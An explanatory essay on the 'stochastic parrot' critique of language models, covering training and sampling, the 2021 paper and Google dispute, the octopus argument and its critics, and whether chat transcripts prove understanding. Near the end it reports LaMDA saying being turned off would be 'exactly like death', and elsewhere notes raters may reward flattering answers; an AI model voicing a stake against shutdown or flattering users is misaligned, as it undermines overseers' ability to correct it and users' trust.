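# The "Stochastic Parrot" Critique of Language Models and the Use of Chat Transcripts as Evidence of Understanding

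## Where the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from and how language models produce text

A language model is a computer program, trained on text, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and can write by using those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The critical name "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. It means roughly that a model strings together wording from its training text, partly at random, without reference to what the words mean. People who reject the description often respond with a transcript, usually a screenshot, of one exchange in which a model did something that seems to need thought. People who accept it point to transcripts full of absurd mistakes. Models produce both kinds of transcript by the same process, which includes a random step.

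### From training text to an answer

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction, which means predicting how likely each candidate token is in a given context. For models that generate text, the context is the preceding text.

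The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses a very large collection of text. At each position in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident misses are penalized heavily. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (often many billions of numbers) to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about geography. The penalty depends only on the model's predictions, not on how it produces them, so storing remembered sentences could lower it, and so could a working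 method for adding numbers.

Older language models, such as n-gram models, were much simpler. An n-gram model estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences, and Bender and colleagues note that it usually uses five or fewer preceding words. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process far longer stretches of text, which is why its output can stay coherent over paragraphs.

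Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick is usually a random draw weighted by the probabilities, called sampling, which is the "stochastic" part. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares sampling to dealing poker hands, where each hand is random but the frequencies of different hands become stable over many deals.

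For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02 (the numbers are invented, and each name is treated as one token). If a thousand people ask the same model, about eighty get Sydney. Someone who asks it twenty times in fresh conversations has about an 81% chance of seeing Sydney at least once, since 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81. Once the model has produced "Sydney", the word becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow, so the model may go on to give a fluent reason for that answer.

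Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers Sydney's probability to below 1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 21%. Always choosing the most likely token removes the random draw, but the answer can still change with the wording of the question, earlier turns in the conversation, or developer instructions that the user never sees.

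A model that has only been pre-trained is hard to converse with. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further. A researcher told Quanta Magazine (2025) that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the work split between teams that build a base model in pre-training and teams that turn it into one that follows instructions, which is called post-training. Part of post-training applies the same penalty as before to example instructions paired with good responses. Another part is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.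 Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

According to the essay *What Was ChatGPT?*, the chatbot turned the prompt from a piece of writing to finish into a question to answer, while the underlying process stayed the same. Chatbots do still generate text token by token, but the claim is less accurate for the probabilities. After reinforcement learning, these depend partly on which answers scored well in training, not only on how a typical document would continue. The 2021 "stochastic parrot" paper predates the chatbots that made this kind of training familiar.

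### Memorisation, generalisation and unfamiliar prompts

Much of the dispute over stochastic parrots is about whether a model memorised a given answer. Memorisation means answering by recalling text from the training data, or a close match to it. A model needs only memorisation to complete "To be, or not to be, that is the" with "question". Models can also recall obscure text. Bender and colleagues cite work that extracted personal information from a language model's training data and found larger models more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

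Generalisation means answering correctly where recall of training text would not be enough. For example, almost certainly no document contains the sum of two twelve-digit numbers picked at random, so a model that repeatedly gets such sums right has some method that works beyond its examples. The method need not resemble the one children learn at school.

An out-of-distribution prompt differs from the model's training data in a way that matters to the answer. The twelve-digit sum hardly qualifies, because although its numbers are new, training text is full of ordinary addition. A better example is a request to translate a sentence into a language invented that morning, with a short dictionary and a page of grammar in the prompt. Even this prompt is only partly unfamiliar, because the dictionary is in English and the grammar may borrow from Latin. Outsiders also seldom know exactly what a model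 was trained on, so calling a prompt out-of-distribution is often an informed guess.

### The 2021 paper

The paper began in 2020, when Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, sent Bender a private message on Twitter asking whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides of ever larger language models. Bender told Quanta Magazine that Gebru saw colleagues pushing to outdo OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that June, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Bender had already joined the debate over whether such systems understand anything, having just co-written a thought experiment about an octopus that imitates human messages.

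The published version lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, also of Google. Slides for a talk by Bender (2022), also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit three more contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says little about parrots. It begins with the environmental damage caused by training large models. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They add that the people harmed by this damage seldom benefit from large English-language models.

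"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" next discusses training data, which it calls "unfathomable," and argues that size does not guarantee diversity. The builders of GPT-2 gathered its text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, a filter that also removes text written by and for gay and transgender people. When a collection becomes too large to document after the fact, its builders have what the paper calls "documentation debt." Models pick up the biases in such data. One study the paper cites found that BERT, a Google model from 2018, associated phrases about people with disabilities with more negative words. A shorter section argues that competing for benchmark scores draws effort away from research that might lead to language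 understanding.

Only then do they discuss the harms of fluent text and introduce the metaphor. The authors write that people make sense of language by forming a picture of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when the speaker is a writer they have never met. They argue that a model's text has no intent to communicate behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader, so readers supply the coherence they find in it. They therefore describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."

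This leads to practical harms when people mistake the text for the words of a person who is accountable for it. Extremists could fill recruitment boards with machine-generated posts that pass for those of real members. Readers may also trust a fluent but wrong translation, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also includes its own example of fluent output, a page of GPT-3's answers about the Wagner mercenary group. According to a footnote, the researchers who produced it took all their examples from the first or second attempt at a prompt. In another footnote, the authors call for evaluation that covers average and worst cases as well as the best ones, which they call "cherry-picked examples". Cherry-picking is showing chosen outputs without saying how many others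 there were or what they were like. The Australian example shows how far this can mislead in either direction.

Near the end, the paper refers to the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" and contrasts that use with speech recognition. The wording suggests that the phrase describes one way of using a model, and Bender has since explained it similarly. In an October 2024 interview, which Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*, she recalled that in late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. For example, a model might rank the possible transcriptions of a recording, where the information came from the person speaking. Warning about models that generate text on their own felt like "thin ice" at the time, because few people used them that way.

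### The dispute at Google

The paper became famous before it was published. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Fortune (2020) reported that the company had earlier asked her to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying at Google, and that Google had accepted her decision to resign. According to DatacenterDynamics, one condition was to learn who had given feedback on the paper. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back.

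MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports Dean's objections. He wrote that the authors had given Google one day for internal review and had ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. The objections that the magazine reported thus concerned procedure, energy and bias, not parrots or meaning. But the magazine counted 128 references in the draft, and a Google researcher in Montreal said that reviewers had only ever checked his own submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google later dismissed Mitchell as well.

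### From a description to a verdict

Language researchers treated the paper as a test of loyalty. Several told Quanta Magazine that colleagues had lined up for or against it, and one left Twitter because of the stress. Outside the field, the phrase became popular after ChatGPT's release. Bender's list of press coverage on her *Stochastic Parrots* page begins with stories about Gebru's exit from Google. It also includes a New Yorker piece from November 2023 in which the writer asks whether their toddler is a stochastic parrot. In March 2023, New York Magazine ran a long profile of Bender by Weil (2023), *You Are Not a Parrot*.

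In January 2024, members of the American Dialect Society (2024) voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of 2023. It trailed "ChatGPT" by 106 votes to 111 in the first round and won the run-off by 147 to 130. The society applied the phrase to the model itself, defining it as a large language model that can produce plausible text "without having any understanding". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used it to label one side of a debate. Predictive Analytics World quoted him as saying that some people believe chatbots understand what they are saying, "and some people believe they are just stochastic parrots."

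Bender has mixed feelings about how the phrase has been used. In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, she said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which surely has an inner life of some kind. She objected to people who take the phrase as an insult to the software and then use it against other people. Her example was a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

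The meaning of the phrase is still unsettled. Bender and Mitchell each published a clarification in 2026, and that October the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage line by line because he no longer knew what others took it to mean. His reading is that such systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. A person could accept that and still expect a model to solve new algebra problems. Experiments can test a different version, the strong parrot claim, according to which surface patterns of which words occur together are enough to explain everything a language model does.

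Sébastien Bubeck was a prominent spokesman for the opposing view. He is a researcher at OpenAI and was previously at Microsoft, where he led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. On 25 March 2025 he and Bender publicly debated whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the Computer History Museum, which hosted the debate, Bender held that a chatbot makes sense only because the people reading it are making sense of it. Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", which he meant as a reason to investigate. Bender and colleagues had used almost the same words in 2021, in the heading over the parrot passage, to warn about readers who find coherence that nobody put there.

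Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the billing suggested. Neither accepted benchmark scores as proof of understanding, and Bubeck ended by calling the models both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting. They disagreed about what should replace the scores. Bubeck thought people should judge a model by interacting with it and probing how deep it can go. Bender said that understanding is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody can check such evidence while the training data stays hidden.

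## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The parrot metaphor draws on an argument that Bender published in July 2020, eight months before the parrot paper, with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a 2018 Twitter discussion that people in the field sometimes call the Semantics Megathread. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They meant this as a limit in principle, so if they are right, neither more text nor a bigger model would help.

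### The premises

The argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) depends heavily on its definitions of form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not language. It is written as a set M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in M links an expression *e* to an intent *i* that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*, as a guest does on hearing "Open the window!" and realising which window the host wants open.

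Listeners often need more than the words to understand what a speaker means. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The person has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

With those definitions, the argument goes like this:

1. To understand an expression is to connect it with something outside language, namely what the speaker intends and the things the speaker is talking about.
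2. A language model's training data contains only linguistic form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the connection.
4. So a system that trains only on form cannot learn to understand language.

Bender and Koller offer premise 1 as a working definition. Premise 2 was accurate for the systems they had in mind, such as BERT and GPT-2, because they used "language model" to mean a system trained only on string prediction. Premise 3 needs the most support, and they defend it mainly with thought experiments.

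### The octopus, the Java programs and the Thai library

Two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and cannot visit or see the islands. Over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It may also notice that certain words appear in similar contexts and can replace one another. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

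Small talk goes well because its purpose is mostly social and a reply only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for B's opinion. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but the wording resembles earlier messages about ropes and nails. B tended to answer those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A takes the stock phrase as an opinion about the catapult. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's plea.

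The catapult exchange is about what lies behind a conversation that goes well. The bear example is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". As a forecast about chatbots, the example has not held up, because people have written a great deal about bears and improvised weapons, and a current chatbot can turn that writing into usable advice. A defender can fairly object that O had only two people's messages to learn from. But then the outcome depends on how much the text covers, and Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text is irrelevant.

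Their reason is that people always have new things to say, so that O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". That follows only if memorising pairs is the only alternative to understanding. A child who learns to add learns a general method rather than storing infinitely many sums. Experiments are needed to determine whether a system trained on text can learn such methods.

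A second thought experiment imagines a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes no compiler and no record of what any program outputs. Someone then asks the model to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test "ridiculous", and they make it unfair deliberately to show that the data lacks the information the task requires.

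Colleagues replied that the data does contain some of it, because shared code includes unit tests, short checks that specify the output expected for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed, but said the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests, which would amount to partial grounding (a link between words and the world). This looks like the weakest answer in the paper. A unit test is text like the rest of the file, and predicting the expected output correctly can require working out what the program does. If code contains evidence about what code does, then prose may contain evidence about the world, since people constantly describe what happened when they did things.

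Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, put a human in the octopus's position. Bender asked listeners to imagine trying to learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and Thai food but nobody to talk to, after someone had removed every document containing pictures or any language other than Thai. They could look for frequently repeated sequences and guess that these are grammatical words, or look for a book that is obviously a translation of one they know. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work. The example conveys very well how stuck a beginner would be, but it is less convincing about machines, because nobody has good intuitions about what a learner could extract by comparing every sentence in the library with every other.

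Research on children supports the idea that people need more than form to learn a language. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn names for things more readily from an adult who is attending to the same object. These findings are about children, and a system that processes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime might learn differently, or might learn something else.

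Researchers had built translation systems by training on text in two languages separately, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that second interpretation is allowed, no score on a translation test could refute their argument, and the same reply can be given for any other task.

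### Readers who supply the meaning

The catapult exchange leads to a second argument, about the reader. A takes O's reply as praise because English sentences normally come from people who mean something by them. Bender and Koller point to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 to which people formed attachments even though they knew it was a program. Bender and colleagues later based their warning about fluent text on the same point.

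This is a sound warning about transcripts. A reader who finds a chatbot's reply wise or sympathetic has learned little about how the chatbot produced it, since the same reader might find wisdom in a horoscope. But readers also fill in a great deal when they read a human author, so their contribution does not show that the chatbot contributed nothing. Some output can also be judged without a charitable reader, such as a computer program that can be tested or a sum that can be checked.

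Developers can steer a model towards certain styles or topics, and someone might mistake this steering for an intention to communicate. In a footnote to the parrot paper, Bender and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This test doesn't depend on the model's abilities, so even a perfectly reliable model could fail it.

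### A description, and a remark about chance

In May 2026, a little over five years after the parrot paper, Bender published a Q&A about the phrase in her post *Stochastic Parrots*. She had been following its use on social media, at first because she was interested, as a linguist, in how a new phrase develops from its beginning.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the phrase "stochastic parrot" to sum up its description of a language model. The description says that a model puts language together "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning", and either claim could be wrong. Both rest on the 2020 argument that text alone cannot teach meaning.

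Bender has also made claims that an experiment could contradict. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, before the release of her 2025 book *The AI Con*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she compared asking a chatbot to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock replies to yes-or-no questions. She also criticized systems that look up documents before answering, saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

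The comparison of a language model to a Magic 8 Ball is easy to test if taken literally. A Magic 8 Ball's reply has no connection with the question. Someone who guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each will average 25 correct answers, and will reach 40 less than once in a thousand attempts. The chance of guessing the sum of two twelve-digit numbers is far below one in a billion. A model that repeatedly does much better than this is not right by chance, whether or not it understands the questions.

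Bender may have meant something milder, that nothing in the process aims at truth, so a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. But a thermometer has no aims either, and its readings aren't correct by luck. Whether a model's true sentences are lucky depends on whether the facts influence its output, and how reliably.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, offer an account that is easier to defend. A model asked who first walked on the Moon produces "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training text. A model trained only on astrology would produce answers that astrologers find plausible. This account predicts that a model will do well where accurate text is plentiful and badly where text is scarce or mistaken, a pattern very different from chance.

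### What relations between words can carry

Critics of premise 3 start from how much structure text contains. By analogy, someone could have a table of the distances between fifty towns, with the names in a script they cannot read. They could still draw a map from the distances alone, although it might be rotated or mirrored. They would have learned something true about how the towns are arranged, but would not know which dot is which place.

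Some philosophers think this kind of structure is a large part of meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss conceptual role semantics in their survey of these debates, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. On this theory, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences. Its supporters cite "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although nobody can point to a clear example of either. People use such concepts when they write, so their text contains a lot of evidence about how the concepts are related.

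In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply to the octopus argument that people also have no direct access to most of what they know and rely on what others found out. Earlier knowledge, they argue, can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as pointing or touching can. Human writing reflects centuries of observation and experiment, so a learner could acquire knowledge of the world from it indirectly. Gomes and Shyam add that this implies nothing positive about what current systems can do.

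Another defence concerns reference, the link between a name and the thing it names. On a theory associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because a chain of earlier speakers connects the person's use of the name to the man. A model may inherit the same link from its training text. The usual objection is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report several replies, one of which is to drop the requirement, since children and people who repeat a name mechanically seem to refer without any such intention. Inheritance explains new names less well, such as the labels a model gives to the parts of a picture it has just drawn out of keyboard characters.

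Bender and Koller's best reply is that relations among words do not connect those words to things. In Harnad's example, which they cite, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary goes from one definition to the next without ever learning what any word refers to. The philosopher Ned Block, in his version of conceptual role semantics, also assumed that the network was connected to a creature's senses and behaviour. A model trained only on text has neither in any straightforward way. It is also uncertain whether statistical associations count as inferences.

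Even so, the two sides are closer than the slogans suggest. Bender and Koller themselves wrote that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. How much it learned is then an empirical question, and an incomplete reflection may be enough for some tasks.

### What next-token prediction leaves open

Outside philosophy, people often make a shorter form of the argument, that the model only predicts the next token and so cannot be reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the task that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, compare training with evolution, in which the simple goals of survival and reproduction led animals to defend territory and form social bonds.

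Next-token prediction also includes many different tasks. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and that predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a simple logic problem. A model might pass both by recall, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

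Sceptics reasonably reply that none of this shows what the model did learn. Floridi and colleagues argue that models acquire the appearance of reasoning from people's writing, which is full of reasoning. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In their view, a text-only model can generate such hypotheses but cannot check them against reality. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy because it elicits a style of writing that goes with correct solutions in the training text.

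Floridi and colleagues may be right about that, but their account and its rivals predict much of the same visible behaviour, and the training objective is compatible with any of them. To decide between them, researchers have to compare the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems or look for the computation inside the model.

Millière and Buckner raise a narrower difficulty that the reply does not resolve. Predicting tokens gives a model's internal states the function of tracking language, but it is less obvious that they also gain the function of tracking the world. A state that helps to predict the word "rain" might only have the function of anticipating that word.

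### Images, ratings and test results

Premise 2 is no longer true of most well-known chatbots. Many are trained on images as well as text, and post-training also uses people's preferences and automatic checks.

Bender and Koller wrote that if developers add grounding data to the text, a system could conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". They named text accompanied by photos as one way to provide grounding. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs with nothing connecting the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. The model lacks the connection between words and images that captions would supply. Bender and Koller also said that their argument did not apply to models with further training on reading-comprehension questions, because those examples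 specify how pieces of text are related.

Human ratings may supply another link to the world. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal that training on people's preferences can give a model's internal states a function that involves the world. If raters prefer true answers, training favours internal states that help produce them, and so selects partly for getting the facts right. Automatic checks strengthen this link in some subjects. When the training software runs a program that the model has written, the result depends on what the program does, which is the information that the Java model lacked.

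Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, conclude from this kind of training that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but not reasoning models, which can test a line of thought, notice an error and use their own intermediate text to continue. They worry that the metaphor leads people to underestimate the systems and therefore the risks of using them. They still regard reasoning models as poorly grounded and short on common sense, so they expect brittle results.

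A defender of the original argument can answer that these additions provide little grounding. Ratings judge whole responses and need not reward truth, since raters may prefer an answer that flatters them or merely sounds right. Captioned photographs are still very different from a parent and child looking at the same dog. Checks work best in programming and mathematics, where meaning depends little on the physical world. These are fair complaints about how much grounding current models get, but they no longer amount to an argument from principle. How much grounding is enough for which tasks is an empirical question.

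### The same argument turned on people

Grzankowski and colleagues group the "only predicts tokens" arguments with others that use a system's origins or mechanism to explain away its apparent abilities. They object that the same reasoning would rule out thought in people. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a person's every remark as the activity of cells, but few people would conclude that the person had no thoughts, because the two accounts describe the same event at different levels. Anyone who argues that a model cannot reason because it is "just multiplying matrices" therefore has to explain why the argument does not also apply to a person, whose brain is "just neurons firing."

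They add that such explanations predict very little. One can say that a model predicted the next token whether it solves a new puzzle or fails. By comparison, the hypothesis that a model relies on superficial patterns can be tested, because it implies that small changes to a puzzle should worsen the model's performance.

Bender and Koller base their argument on how words are learned. Children learn them while seeing and handling things in the company of other speakers, and a text-trained model does not. This difference is real, and pointing it out does not cast doubt on human understanding, so their argument is easier to defend than an appeal to matrix multiplication. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the critics assume, more than they show, that understanding requires such a history. Bender and colleagues infer from the training data that a model can have no picture of its reader's state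 of mind. But a model might acquire one while learning to predict what people write, or while training on what people prefer, and it is difficult to prove that it has not.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that an explanation from training may well succeed in one case, a model's reports of experience. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, joy and the colour red, and a model trained on it would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its reports are therefore poor evidence that it has experiences. This argument is harder to apply to solving a logic problem, because a correct solution demonstrates the ability in question unless the model copied a ready-made solution.

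### Five claims under one name

People who call a model a stochastic parrot can mean quite different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims and objects that critics who lose the argument over one can switch to another without saying so. Most of the dispute over transcripts concerns five of these claims.

| Claim | What the critic means | What could count against it |
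|---|---|---|
| Recombination | The model joins up word sequences from its training text according to how they usually combine | Correct answers that no recombination of familiar wording would supply |
| Brittleness | The model succeeds on familiar versions of a task and fails when the task changes | Accuracy that holds up on altered and unfamiliar versions |
| Wrong inner process | The answer may be right, but the model did not reach it by reasoning | Evidence of the required process, once the critic has named it |
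| No accountability | No speaker stands behind the words and answers for them | A change in who is responsible, which is a matter for institutions |
| No experience | The model feels nothing and is aware of nothing | No agreed test exists |

The other two claims in the post are that a model cannot really update its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training, and that it has no goals of its own.

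A language model that reads at most the last thousand tokens is formally a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state. Its state is the whole thousand-token context. The post is therefore too quick to reject the recombination claim on the ground that language models are not Markov chains. A better reason to reject it is that the model's probabilities cannot come from a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts of that length, and almost none of them has ever occurred. The model has to compute its probabilities from what the context has in common with text it trained on. It is an open question whether what they have in common is similar wording or something deeper.

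A similar point rules out the crudest version of the claim, that the model looks up stored replies. Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each exchange in a gigantic database. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They think a more careful sceptic would say that models interpolate, handling cases close enough to their training examples and failing on those further away. This version overlaps with the claim that models are brittle, and the same experiments bear on both.

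Brittleness is the easiest of the five to test, although it comes in degrees. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating an ability as either present at human level or entirely absent. A model that fails one altered puzzle in five has a weakness worth knowing about, but its success on the other four also needs an explanation.

Only some critics' versions of the claim about inner process can be tested. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the post cites, holds that reasoning requires operations on explicit symbols and that systems without them will fail to generalise in predictable ways. Researchers can check this partly by testing a model's behaviour and partly by examining its internal states. A critic who accepts every correct answer and every finding about the mechanism, but still maintains that "real" reasoning is missing, is making an untestable claim.

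Accountability and experience matter regardless of how capable a model is. A hospital needs to know who is responsible for a mistaken summary of a patient's visit, and if a model could suffer, that would matter morally even if it could not solve hard problems. A transcript of a model solving a hard problem therefore does not answer someone who raises either concern.

### The strong parrot claim

It helps to have one definite claim to test in experiments. The most useful candidate is the strong parrot claim, that surface patterns of word co-occurrence are enough to explain everything a language model does. This goes further than the 2020 argument, which is about meaning, so Bender need not accept it. But many people who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss a transcript seem to rely on something like it.

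"Surface patterns" here means which words and phrases occur near one another, in what order and how often. It also includes the octopus's method of substituting words that occur in similar surroundings. It excludes any method of working out an answer from the facts stated in a question, such as carrying digits in a sum or keeping track of who has the key in a story. Without this exclusion the claim would be empty, because addition is also a pattern, and anything a model did would count as following one.

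So understood, the claim has consequences that people can check:

- A model should do better on questions whose wording is common in its training text than on equally hard questions whose wording is rare.
- If someone changes one fact in a familiar question, so that the correct answer changes while most of the words stay the same, the model should tend to give the old answer.
- On a task with no close relative in the training text, such as translating into a newly invented language, accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing.
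- Inside the model, researchers should find no states that track the situation a text describes and that change the answer in a sensible way when someone alters them.

A sceptic has to decide before the test how similar a training example must be to the question to explain a correct answer. Otherwise, the sceptic can treat any success as evidence that the training data contained something similar. Someone who claims that the model understands must also show that the question was new in the respect that matters, which takes more than changing a few names.

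The claim covers everything a model does, so a single well-controlled exception refutes it. The model could still parrot much of the time. For example, it could add twelve-digit numbers by a general method and, in its next reply, recite the stock answer to a riddle even though the user had changed the riddle.

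## What one impressive output can show

People who respond to the "stochastic parrot" critique with a screenshot of a chat are usually making an existence argument. They argue that if a critic says language models cannot do something, one example of a model doing it is enough to prove the critic wrong, just as watching someone swim one length is enough to show that they can swim.

A correct answer from a language model refutes the strong parrot claim only if it meets three conditions. Neither the answer nor a close match can appear in the training text, because the model could then have recalled it. The answer must be too specific to have come up by luck in the number of attempts people made. And the person asking must not have supplied it through hints or editing. If an answer meets all three conditions, something in the model works out answers of that kind, and the strong parrot claim is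 false.

One failure proves much less than one impressive output. The model may have drawn an unlikely token, misread an ambiguous question, or lacked a fact that has nothing to do with reasoning. In July 2026 a mathematician used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Within days, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) described asking Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake because nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because the discovery was newer than its training text. It would be wrong to conclude from this reply that Claude models can't do algebra.

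The asymmetry is easy to overuse. A model that fails under twenty different wordings probably lacks the ability in any useful form, and an ability that shows up once may be narrow or may work one time in a thousand. The argument is still valid, so the debate should be about whether a given output meets the argument's conditions, which the most famous conversations meet poorly.

### The LaMDA interview

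Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's experimental chatbot, LaMDA, was a person. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) presents his evidence as an interview. In some striking replies, LaMDA interpreted a Zen koan, made up a fable in which it was a wise old owl, and said that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me".

According to a note at the end of the internal version, Lemoine had four conversations with LaMDA on 28 March 2022, and an unnamed collaborator had five more two days later. They merged the nine conversations, shortened them and changed the order of some exchanges. They also reworded some of their own questions, marking these "[edited]", and sometimes joined LaMDA's replies into one where they had typed "continue". They say they didn't change LaMDA's words, and they gave colleagues links to the full logs, which most people who post transcripts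 don't do. The note at the top of Lemoine's public version mentions the separate sessions and the edited prompts, but not the new order or the joined replies.

The questions weakened the interview as evidence more than the editing did. LaMDA began by introducing itself as a friendly "automatic language model for dialog applications". A few lines later, Lemoine said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. He later told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. For a system trained to continue conversations, agreeing was the obvious reply. Nobody in the interview asked LaMDA, with equal confidence, to confirm that it was *not* sentient. That would have taken a few minutes, and if LaMDA had agreed with both suggestions, it would have shown that neither answer was good evidence.

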